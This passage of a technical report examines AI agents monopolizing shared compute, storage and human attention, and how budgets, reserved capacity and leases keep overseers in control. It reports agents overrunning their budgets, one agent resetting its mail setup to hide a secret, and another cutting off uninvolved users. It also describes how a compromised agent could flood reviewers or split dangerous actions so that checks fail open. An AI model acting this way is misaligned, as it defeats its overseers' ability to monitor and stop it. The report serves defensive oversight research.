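In a denial-of-service test, a researcher who didn't own the agents asked two of them to remember every conversation. Each created a file that grew with every exchange. The researcher then sent more than ten emails with attachments of about 10 megabytes each, and after the tenth, the owner confirmed that the mail server had stopped providing service. The agents had not warned the owner about their growing storage use.

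Ten 10-megabyte attachments total only 100 megabytes, or 0.5% of one agent's storage, so the mail server probably hit a smaller limit of its own. Anyone with the address could also have sent them without the agents' cooperation. The growing memory files are better evidence about agents, but they did not cause the failure. Shapira and colleagues don't say how long the outage lasted or whether anyone else depended on the server.

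One agent in the same study also cut off people's access twice without exhausting any resource, so a monitor of memory and spending would not have detected either incident. In one case, it reset its local email setup to hide a secret it had agreed to keep, and its owner had to reinstall the setup. In the other, a researcher pressed it to leave the chat server, and it stopped answering uninvolved users until its owner told it to stay.

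### Why the reports can't establish frequency or intent

None of these sources can show how often agents monopolize resources, because nobody counted the runs in which nothing went wrong. Shapira and colleagues say they set out to show that such failures can happen, not to estimate their rate. The reports from real use are also a biased sample, probably with too many large bills and too few delays to other agents. Someone who receives a large invoice has a reason to investigate it, while a worker whose tests take three times as long may leave no record beyond a late result.

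According to an April 2026 Cloud Security Alliance report cited by Cross, most companies running agents had at least one agent-related incident in the previous year. That count covers incidents of every kind, and a company with thousands of agents counts the same as a company with one.

METR, which evaluates AI models, maintains a more systematic collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*. It contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR took 18 from its own evaluations, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. Of the 24 public cases, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models. That probably has more to do with how much Anthropic publishes than with how its agents compare with others. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

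The list is also a poor guide to resource use. METR scores each case by how far the agent exceeded its task and how much it concealed, not by what other users lost. An agent that loops because a tool failed might not qualify for the list, since it is still trying to do what its user asked.

Intent is even harder to establish from such reports. The accounting agent's repeated calls are consistent with an ordinary fault, but the usage figures would be the same if an attacker had planted an instruction to keep trying. By contrast, researchers who simulated takeovers knew every agent's instructions and could repeat the run. An agent's own explanation isn't enough to establish intent, because the same model generates it and it may not describe what caused the behaviour.

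Investigators can learn more from complete logs and controlled replays. They could replay the accounting agent's task once with the damaged record and once with a valid one, keeping everything else the same. If the agent looped only with the damaged record, that would suggest a fault in how it handled errors. If it also looped with the valid record, they would have to look for another cause in its instructions or in what it had read.

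## Trials of budgets that agents cannot exceed

The simplest way to limit an agent's resource use is to tell the model its limit, but models often exceed it. In an early example from Han, Wang and colleagues, *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (2024), GPT-4o-mini used 258 tokens to solve an arithmetic problem step by step, 86 when asked to use fewer than 50, and 157 when asked to use fewer than 10. Han and colleagues call this increase under a stricter limit "token elasticity" and explain that the model ignores a limit it can't meet.

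Much newer models overrun their budgets too. In *Agent in a Bottle*, Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues (2026) gave agents 5 million tokens per run to process millions of documents or product listings. The agents could check their remaining tokens at any time and knew that the software would end the run at the limit. The software ended 21 of 60 runs this way, eight of them before the agent had delivered any output. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol noted that it should watch the budget, then started a script that sent thousands of items to the model one after another, and the budget soon ran out.

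Models are also poor at predicting what they will need. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs and asked the model at each step how much more it would use, or whether the task had become impossible. All five models underestimated more often than they overestimated in all four test environments. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after they had used 60% of the budget.

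The limit has to be in software that the agent can't change, because better predictions would not restrain a compromised agent. Anthropic offers two kinds of budget. Its *Task budgets* describes an "advisory" one, in which the model sees a countdown and is supposed to pace itself. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) describes an enforced one, in which the platform adds up the token costs of every thread in a session and pauses the session at the cap.

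### Dividing a budget among sub-agents

A cap on each agent is not enough if agents can create more agents. Ye and Tan therefore propose a conservation rule, under which the budgets that an agent hands to its sub-agents may not add up to more than its own. If the parent has a budget *B* and sub-agent *i* receives $b_i$, then

$$\sum_i b_i \le B$$

The same rule applies at every level of delegation. Ye and Tan also suggest reserving 10–15% of the budget for coordination and unexpected needs, and returning a finished agent's unused tokens to a shared pool.

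Suppose the manager in the example team has 100,000 tokens. It keeps 10,000 in reserve, gives A, B and C 20,000 each and gives D 30,000. D then requests three sub-agents with 12,000 tokens each.

| Step | Manager's reserve | A, B and C | D | D's sub-agents | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager divides the budget | 10,000 | 60,000 | 30,000 | 0 | 0 |
| D starts two sub-agents | 10,000 | 60,000 | 6,000 | 24,000 | 0 |
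| D requests a third, and the software refuses | 10,000 | 60,000 | 6,000 | 24,000 | 0 |
| One sub-agent finishes after using 5,000 and returns 7,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 | 13,000 | 12,000 | 5,000 |
| D starts the third sub-agent | 10,000 | 60,000 | 1,000 | 24,000 | 5,000 |

Every row adds up to 100,000. D could start 90 sub-agents instead of three, but they would have to share the same 30,000 tokens.

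Ye and Tan tested the rule on 50 research topics. For each topic, three agents (a researcher, an analyst and a report writer) worked in sequence under a total budget of 100,000 tokens, and the researcher could make at most six web searches. The allocations stayed within the total in all 50 trials. In one trial, however, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software halted it.

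Both results can be true because the rule, as tested, limits only how many tokens the software allocates, and agents can use more than their allocation. Allocations of 40,000, 30,000 and 30,000 tokens satisfy the rule. If the first agent then uses 56,000 and the others use their full shares, the total is 116,000, although only 100,000 were allocated. Ye and Tan also state a stronger rule, that total consumption may not exceed the budget, but counting allocation violations doesn't test it. Any program that adds correctly should have zero allocation violations. The halted agent is better evidence that the enforcement works, although it had already exceeded its allocation by 40%.

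### Why checks between actions allow overshoot

Ye and Tan's software checks an agent's token use between actions because the provider reports the full token count only after a model call ends. An agent that has used 39,000 of its 40,000 tokens passes the check. If its next call uses 17,000, its total reaches 56,000, and the software can block only the following call.

The problem gets worse when several agents draw on one budget at the same time. If *k* calls can run at once and each uses at most *m* tokens, total use can reach almost

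$$B + km$$

Five agents with a total budget of 100,000 tokens and calls of up to 20,000 tokens can use almost 200,000. Capping the size of each call reduces the overshoot, so a cap is useful even with a total budget.

### Reserving the worst case

Software can stop an agent from exceeding its budget by reserving the highest possible cost of each call before sending it. If the remaining budget doesn't cover that amount, the software refuses the call. Otherwise it sends the call, charges the actual cost and releases the rest. Khan tested this method with live models in *Token Budgets* (2026). At one low spending limit, all 30 runs without reservations exceeded the limit, while none of the 30 runs with reservations did. In tests with a single agent, a four-line Python counter that used the same cost estimates worked just as well as Khan's much longer program.

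The drawback is that reserved tokens sit idle. Khan's default estimates reserved four to six times what calls used. A company with 1,000 sessions a day at an average of $0.50 would have to commit $3,000 a day to cover $500 of use. In a team, one agent's reservation can also block another agent. If 30,000 tokens remain and each call reserves 25,000 but uses only 5,000, only one worker can call the model at a time, although the budget would cover six calls. A then has to wait while D holds tokens it won't use.

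More accurate estimates reduce the waste. With the default estimate, reservations averaged 6.2 times the actual cost, but the median was only 2.5 times, so a minority of calls with very large reservations caused much of the waste. An adaptive estimate lowered the median to 2.1. Counting tokens with a tokenizer lowered it to between 1.0 and 1.1 but added about one to two seconds to each call.

Reservation works only if the software uses the true maximum. Khan warns that providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the cap on output length may not cover. For reasoning models, Khan therefore recommends relying first on the provider's limits on reasoning, with reservation as a second safeguard.

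Two agents can also reserve the same tokens. Suppose 10,000 remain and A and D each want to reserve 8,000. If the software checks both requests against the balance before subtracting either, both calls go out. Khan collected 63 confirmed budget overruns from public reports, and 11 of them involved this kind of race. When Khan reproduced it, the unprotected program exceeded the budget in all 30 runs. Three protected versions, including a Python counter with a lock, never did. Khan's own version uses the programming language Rust, whose compiler rejects code that copies a budget or uses it again after handing it to another agent, so developers don't have to remember to add a lock.

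*Agent libOS* (2026) combines reservation with delegation. It charges each operation to the agent that performs it and to every agent above it, up to the root. If a call may have gone out but the amount it used is unknown, the software charges the full reservation.

### How agents can spend the same allowance twice

A lock in one program can't protect a budget that several machines track separately, or one whose count the program loses when it restarts. Docker's *Budget*, the manual for a similar feature in its agent software, describes a spending cap that covers every agent in a run. But the software keeps the count in memory, so a session resumed after a server restart gets a fresh allowance, even though its conversation and total cost were saved.

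*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows how a system can overspend even when every allocation is correct. Suppose a team may make two paid calls, and workers A and B receive one each. B makes its call. A sends its request, but the reply gets lost. After a timeout, the manager assumes that A has failed and gives A's call to B, which makes a second call. Then A's original request goes through, so the team has made three calls instead of two.

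Retries and network failures can have the same effect. If a worker repeats a request because the reply was late, the service may carry it out twice. If a network failure separates two machines that both have a record of one remaining call, each may use it. Agents can also count an allowance twice when they combine their work. If two agents each report 5,000 tokens left from a shared allowance, a third that adds the reports would count 10,000.

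Zhu and Wang's system prevents these errors by giving every unit of budget exactly one owner and keeping uncertain requests charged:

- When an agent delegates part of its budget, the software removes that part from the agent before the recipient can use it. Neither can spend it during the transfer.
- Before sending a request, the software reserves its maximum cost and saves the reservation to disk. Each request has a unique key, so a gateway in front of the paid service can recognize a retry and return the earlier result.
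- If no reply arrives, the reservation stays charged. The software releases it only after a verified receipt shows a lower cost, or after the gateway confirms that the request never ran and blocks it from running later.
- If a worker disappears, the gateway refuses new requests made with its old allowance before the software gives any of that allowance to a replacement. This is called fencing.
- If nobody can establish what happened to a request, the operator can write off its reservation permanently.

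At every moment, the units satisfy

$$A + T + R + Q + C + F = B$$

where the terms on the left are the units that are available, in transfer, reserved, uncertain, spent and written off, and *B* is the budget originally issued. In the example with two calls, A's unit would stay in *Q* after the timeout. The software would refuse B's second call, and the team would make at most two calls whether or not A's request had gone through.

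This guarantees that the actual cost of settled requests plus the maximum cost of uncertain ones never exceeds the issued budget, even if machines crash or the network splits. The guarantee holds only if every paid request passes through the gateway, the gateway can enforce a maximum cost per request, and the receipts are accurate. If D has a password that lets it call the service directly, the guarantee does not cover D's spending.

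The guarantee can also leave agents unable to work. Zhu and Wang prove that when two machines are disconnected, no system can let each spend the same unallocated unit whenever it needs to and also ensure that they never both spend it. Neither machine can tell whether the other has received a request, so if each must approve its own request, both will approve when both receive one. The system can avoid this by assigning the unit to one machine in advance, but the other must then refuse requests even if the unit is idle.

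Zhu and Wang tested the design by having a program check all 16,592 reachable states of a small model with two budget units and two agents. It found no violations. They also built a prototype that stores its records in two databases and ran it through ten scenarios, killing a process nine times at critical moments. None of the ten runs exceeded the budget, but a version that refunded requests after a timeout did.

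These tests used scripted requests instead of language models. That is reasonable for testing the accounting, which doesn't depend on why an agent makes a request, but it doesn't show how well agents work under such a system. The prototype also left out budget transfers between machines and the merging of several agents' budgets, which Zhu and Wang tested only in the small models.

### A total budget does not limit the rate of use

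Zhu and Wang acknowledge that their system can't stop a compromised worker from wasting its own allowance, and they recommend adding rate limits. A budget limits an agent's total use, but an agent that uses its budget too quickly may still harm other agents.

Suppose the example team's model server accepts 100,000 tokens a minute and D has a budget of 1 million tokens for a long job. If D sends requests as fast as the server accepts them, it uses the server's full capacity for ten minutes. D stays within its budget, but the manager and the other three workers can't use the model during that time. Splitting the budget correctly and reserving tokens for every call would not prevent this.

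If D also had a rate limit of 20,000 tokens a minute, the others would share 80,000 a minute and D would need 50 minutes to use up its budget. But a rate limit without a budget does not cap total use. At 20,000 tokens a minute, an agent stuck in a loop uses 28.8 million tokens in a day without exceeding the limit.

A fixed rate limit also slows D when no other agent needs the server, which the fair schedulers described earlier avoid. Neither a token budget nor a token rate limit helps if D holds a lock for the ten minutes.

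### What tight limits cost legitimate work

An operator who sets a budget low enough to stop a runaway agent early may also stop useful work. Ye and Tan measured this with pairs of agents that wrote and reviewed code for 70 programming problems. With a limit of 50,000 tokens and three rounds of revision, the agents solved 37 problems (52.9%), compared with 42 (60.0%) when they had no token limit and up to six rounds. The difference could be due to chance, but 70 problems are too few to rule out a real loss.

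Average use fell by 90%, from 34,606 tokens to 3,461. Without the token limit, the standard deviation was about 73,000 tokens, roughly twice the average, so a few runs with very high use probably accounted for much of the reduction. The limited agents also received regular updates on their remaining budget, so the test doesn't show how much of the reduction came from enforcement alone.

A budget limit can lower scores more on longer jobs. Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs that had reached the 5-million-token limit, this time without the limit. On a task that required agents to detect AI-written text, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1, the average rose from 0.713 to 0.929 for Claude Opus 5 and from 0.500 to 0.800 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Overall, though, the extra tokens did not fix most of the weak results. Originally, 48 of the 60 runs scored clearly below what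 the same model achieved when it handled items one at a time, and 47 still did when the repeated runs replaced the originals.

Stopping hopeless runs early would leave more tokens for long tasks that are going well. When Lin and colleagues stopped agents that judged their own task impossible, they saved 28–64% of the tokens in failed runs but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This method can supplement an enforced limit but not replace it, because a faulty or compromised agent may never report that its task is impossible.

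Pausing at the limit is less disruptive than ending the run, since the agent can continue if the operator approves more. Anthropic's enforced budget works this way, and the operator can raise the cap during a session. In the example team, the manager could give D extra tokens from the 10,000 in reserve or from what finished workers return, without taking any from A. D must not be able to approve its own increase.

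## How overseers keep access when a shared system is overloaded

A budget limits what worker D can use, but an overseer still has to decide whether to raise it, lower it or stop D. To do this during an overload, the overseer needs current information, time to judge it and a stop command that reaches D. All three can fail if they depend on the queues that the agents use.

Suppose the example team's model server handles one request at a time in order of arrival, and D has just submitted 20 requests that each take half a minute.

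- The monitoring program asks the same model to summarize the agents' logs. Its request waits ten minutes, so the human reads about a situation that is already ten minutes old.
- D also raises 50 approval prompts just before worker A raises one. At two minutes per decision, the human reaches A's prompt after 100 minutes, or gets there sooner by giving each one less thought.
- The human tells the manager to stop D. The manager has to call the model before it can act on the message, so the order waits behind D's requests. If D has filled the disk that holds the mailboxes, the manager's message to D then fails as well.

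A team lead with sole control of the job tools, like the one in *Worse Together*, has the same weakness if the lead calls the same model server.

### Reserved capacity in Kubernetes

Engineers have dealt with this problem in Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on a cluster of machines. Programs and administrators control a cluster by sending requests to its API server. A simple cap on the number of requests running at once can keep this server from crashing, but it can't ensure that the important requests get through. Kubernetes' *API Priority and Fairness*, part of the manual for version 1.36, describes a feature that divides the capacity in three steps:

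1. Rules sort each request by who sent it and what it asks for, and assign it to a priority level.
2. Each level has its own limit on how many requests can run at once, counted in "seats". A request that lists many objects takes several seats because it burdens the server more.
3. Within a level, fair queueing divides the seats between flows. A flow is usually all the requests from one user, or all those that concern one part of the cluster.

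A level can lend some of its unused seats. Suppose a model server can run 20 requests at a time and reserves four of those seats for overseers. If the overseers' level can lend half of its seats, agents can use up to 18, and two always stay available to overseers. If it can lend all four, agents might occupy all 20, and an urgent request would have to wait for a call to finish. Holding back two seats keeps a tenth of the server's capacity from the agents but lets an urgent request start immediately.

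Kubernetes assigns each flow a small set of queues from a larger shared pool, so a light user whose set only partly overlaps with a heavy user's still has a clear queue. With 128 queues and sets of eight, the chance that heavy users cover a light user's whole set is about 1 in 300,000 if there are four of them and 2.7% if there are sixteen. With 32 queues and sets of 12, sixteen heavy users would almost certainly cover it. If D's sub-agents had separate accounts, each would count as another heavy user, because Kubernetes doesn't trace flows back to a root agent.

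The suggested settings have separate priority levels for machines' health updates, the cluster's own controllers and programs that users run. Requests from one group of administrators skip the limits, so the server handles them at once. Commands from other people share a default level with all remaining traffic, so an on-call engineer outside that group may have to wait. SoCal Linux Expo's *Kubernetes API Priority and Fairness* (2026), slides from a conference talk, advises operators to choose a suitable class for administrators' requests and to give non-critical programs lower priority.

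Exemptions have to be rare, since an exempt sender can flood the server. The manual warns of this for health checks, which a hostile sender could imitate because they arrive without credentials. An exemption only lets requests skip the queue, so it doesn't help if the server itself stops responding.

Engineers at OpenAI lost access in this way in December 2024. Willison (2024), in *13th December 2024*, quotes OpenAI's explanation that a new monitoring service made thousands of machines send resource-intensive requests at the same time. The requests overwhelmed the API servers in most of the large clusters, and OpenAI's services were down for about four hours. OpenAI (2024) reports that the repair was very slow because engineers were locked out. Since a monitoring tool caused the overload, monitoring programs need limits too, and only a stop command and a few other rare requests should be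 exempt.

A check can also deadlock with the system it protects. The Kubernetes manual describes a server that needs a second program's approval for a request, while that program sends its own request back to the server. If the program's request queues behind those awaiting approval, neither side can proceed. In the example team, this could happen if four jobs filled every place on the code server while waiting for a checker that needed a place there to inspect their files. Giving the checker's requests a higher priority level, or exempting them from the queue, prevents this.

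### Reserves in operating systems

Operating systems and databases keep similar reserves on a single machine. By default, ext4, a common Linux file system, reserves 5% of a disk for the administrator. Linux also reserves up to 8 megabytes of memory so that an administrator can log in and kill a process. PostgreSQL, a widely used database, keeps three connections for its administrators.

On a 40-gigabyte disk, the ext4 reserve is 2 gigabytes, more than enough for a shutdown message after D has filled the rest. But this works only if the program that writes the message has administrator rights and D doesn't. If D also runs as the administrator, it could use up the reserve too. Developers often run agents this way inside an isolated environment because it makes installing software easier.

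### When operators lose their tools with the network

Reserved capacity doesn't help if the whole shared system fails. On 4 October 2021, a maintenance command at Facebook disconnected the network between its data centers. A bug in the program meant to block such commands let it through. Facebook (2021) explains that engineers could not reach the data centers over the normal network or the separate emergency network, and many of their tools for investigating outages had also stopped working. According to Communications of the ACM, news reports said that staff could not log on to internal communication tools either.

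Facebook had to send engineers to the data centers, where physical security and equipment designed to be hard to modify slowed them down. The company still considered this protection worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. It planned more testing and drills, including ways to simulate the loss of the whole network.

The outage at the Canadian telecommunications company Rogers on 8 July 2022 is closer to resource monopolization, because one part of the network overloaded another. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecommunications regulator, traces the outage to staff removing a filter from some routers. Those routers then sent far too much routing data to the core routers, which had no overload limit. The core routers ran out of processor time and memory and crashed within minutes. More than 12 million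 customers lost service, many of them for about a day.

The network that Rogers used to manage its equipment depended on the same core routers, so staff could not inspect or repair them remotely. Many staff also relied on Rogers for their own phones and internet. Almost five hours into the outage, the company was sending competitors' SIM cards to its sites so that staff could talk to each other. Engineers lacked the error logs and had several recent changes to consider, so they took about 14 hours to find the cause.

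Xona Partners made recommendations for all network operators. Most have a rough equivalent for the example team:

| Recommendation after the Rogers outage | Possible equivalent for the agent team |
|---|---|
| Set overload limits on routers | Limit the size and number of D's requests |
| Separate the management network physically and logically | Let the human stop D's machine directly, without using the agents' message channel |
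| Get backup connections from another provider | Run the monitoring program on a separate model account or server |
| Give key staff a second means of communication | Send urgent alerts outside the orchestration framework |
| Rank alarms and suppress unnecessary ones | Show urgent approval requests first |
| Practise for failures | Try to stop D while the shared systems are full |

Rogers wrote in a July 2026 filing, listed in the CRTC's outage file *General Information*, that it had implemented all the measures the reviewers had recommended to it.

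A separate channel is useful only if it doesn't share a hidden dependency with the main one. Facebook had an emergency network, but it also failed. If the human's stop button uses a separate connection but the same login service as the agents, an overload of that service disables the button too. Drills can reveal such dependencies, but only if they include the failure that exposes them. Rogers held drills before 2022, but they didn't reveal the missing backup connections.

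Operators also have to restart carefully. At Facebook, power use had dropped by tens of megawatts at individual data centers, and a sudden return of all traffic could have caused new failures. Rogers limited how quickly phones could reconnect. If the example team's agents all resumed at once and retried every failed request, they could overload the model server again.

### Human attention as a limited resource

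Human reviewers can be overloaded too, and adding a second model server doesn't give them more time. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a catalogue of threats to agent systems, describes attackers who flood reviewers with requests, complex decisions and false deadlines until the reviewers approve things too quickly. It also describes security agents that receive so many high-priority tasks that they can't deal with real threats. These are possible scenarios, and the catalogue contains no measurements of how often they occur.

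A backlog can last much longer than the flood that caused it. If the human in the example can make 30 decisions an hour and normally receives 20 requests an hour, that leaves ten decisions an hour for catching up. D's 50 extra prompts therefore take five hours to clear.

OWASP recommends ranking requests by risk, approving low-risk ones automatically, limiting how often agents can ask, and spreading the work among reviewers. These measures save time, but the first two depend on judging risk correctly, and D could split a dangerous action into steps that each look harmless. The rate limit is harder to evade, provided the framework holds D's extra requests instead of approving them automatically.

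Operators could also apply fair queueing to the human's attention. If each of the five agents had its own list of prompts and the human took one from each list in turn, A's prompt would wait for the current decision and at most one prompt from each of the other four agents, or about ten minutes instead of 100. An urgent request could still go first.

The maintainers of curl, a data transfer program that runs on billions of devices, have documented an overload of their reviewers that began with a stream of worthless AI-generated security reports. In ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped*, lead developer Daniel Stenberg points out that a person has to assess every report, and that bad reports take longer to assess when they look more convincing. After the project stopped paying rewards for reports, Stenberg wrote that the flow had fallen substantially, although a change of reporting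 site may have contributed.

Better reports then caused a different overload. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *The pressure* that reports were arriving at four to five times the 2024 rate, more than one a day, and that most were detailed and much better than before. In a weekly email of 18 May 2026, Stenberg mentioned 18 reports within 24 hours. That was as many as the project had received in two months two years earlier, and about two weeks' worth even at the 2026 rate. For each genuine flaw, the team has to verify the claim, write a fix, find out when the flaw appeared and publish an explanation, which is work that a junk filter wouldn't have removed.

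In July 2026, the maintainers accepted no vulnerability reports. Stenberg's *What the bliss taught us* describes immediate relief and time for neglected work, but also the risk that a month's worth of reports would arrive in August. The pause could also have delayed repairs, since many reports were about real flaws. By November, Stenberg had counted 81 confirmed vulnerabilities for the year.

The case shows how quickly valid requests can exceed what a small team can review. However, curl's reports came from many people, so a limit per sender would have helped less than it would against D. Stenberg's figures count reports and don't measure whether the maintainers made more mistakes under pressure.

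### Failing open or failing closed

When a check doesn't answer in time, the system has to either let the action through (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed). If the check fails open, D can get a dangerous action past it by keeping the reviewer busy. If it fails closed, D can use the same tactic to stop A, B and C from working. *From Shield to Target* (Zhou et al., June 2026) reports that when several agents shared one safety checker, a single disrupted worker cut throughput by 23.3% and made the others wait about two minutes.

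Facebook's outage shows the danger of failing closed everywhere at once. Its DNS servers, which translate web names into addresses, withdrew from the internet whenever they couldn't reach the data centers, since this usually meant that their own connection was faulty. When the whole internal network failed, they all withdrew, and nobody outside could find Facebook's services even though the DNS servers were still running. If every check in an agent system calls one model server, an overload of that server could likewise block every action that needs approval.

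The choice can depend on the action. Letting D read a public web page and recording it does little harm. A payment or the deletion of a database should wait, because the human can't easily undo it. Separate queues and reserved capacity for the checker make both unchecked actions and delays less common, and a time limit for each agent's checks keeps D's requests from holding up other agents' requests.

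An agent that never receives a stop command usually keeps running. Engineers can prevent this with a lease, a permission to run that expires unless the overseer's program renews it. With a 60-second lease, D would have to stop within a minute of the last renewal, even if the network had failed. However, a fault in the overseer's program would also stop A, B and C. A longer lease reduces such interruptions but lets D run longer after the last renewal.

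The software that enforces the lease has to run outside D's control and end everything D has started, including background programs like those in *Agents of Chaos*. Shutting down D's virtual machine would end background programs running there, but not a job D had started on the shared code server.

### How far these methods carry over to agents

Overseers' traffic can be separated from other traffic whether the other traffic comes from programs or language models. But the details of the method suit agents less well, because their requests take much longer. A log entry in the SoCal Linux Expo slides shows a request that took about half a millisecond, and waiting that long for a seat hardly matters. A model call or a build can take minutes, so an overseer of agents needs a seat that is already free or a server that can interrupt running work.

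The Kubernetes feature was also designed for clients that wait longer after each refusal. An agent may retry at once, or look for another way to get the same result, such as asking worker B to send the request. The feature sorts requests by account, so if D runs under the human's account and the human is an exempt administrator, D's requests skip the limits too. Priority levels can therefore protect others from an agent only if it has its own account.

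Engineers at Facebook and Rogers were dealing with mistakes, but a compromised agent could deliberately attack the reserved channel. The human's emergency access therefore has to be out of D's reach but quick to use. These aims can conflict, as Facebook's experience with its own security measures shows.

The scheduler tests and attack experiments described earlier didn't measure how old a monitoring program's information became or how long a stop command took, so they don't show how well an overseer would keep access during an overload. Testers could measure both in the example team by having D fill the model server, the message channel and the disk in turn. They would record the age of the newest information the human sees and the time from the stop command until D's last process ends. To test the human's judgment, they could hide a few requests that deserve refusal among D's 50 prompts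 and count how many the human approves.
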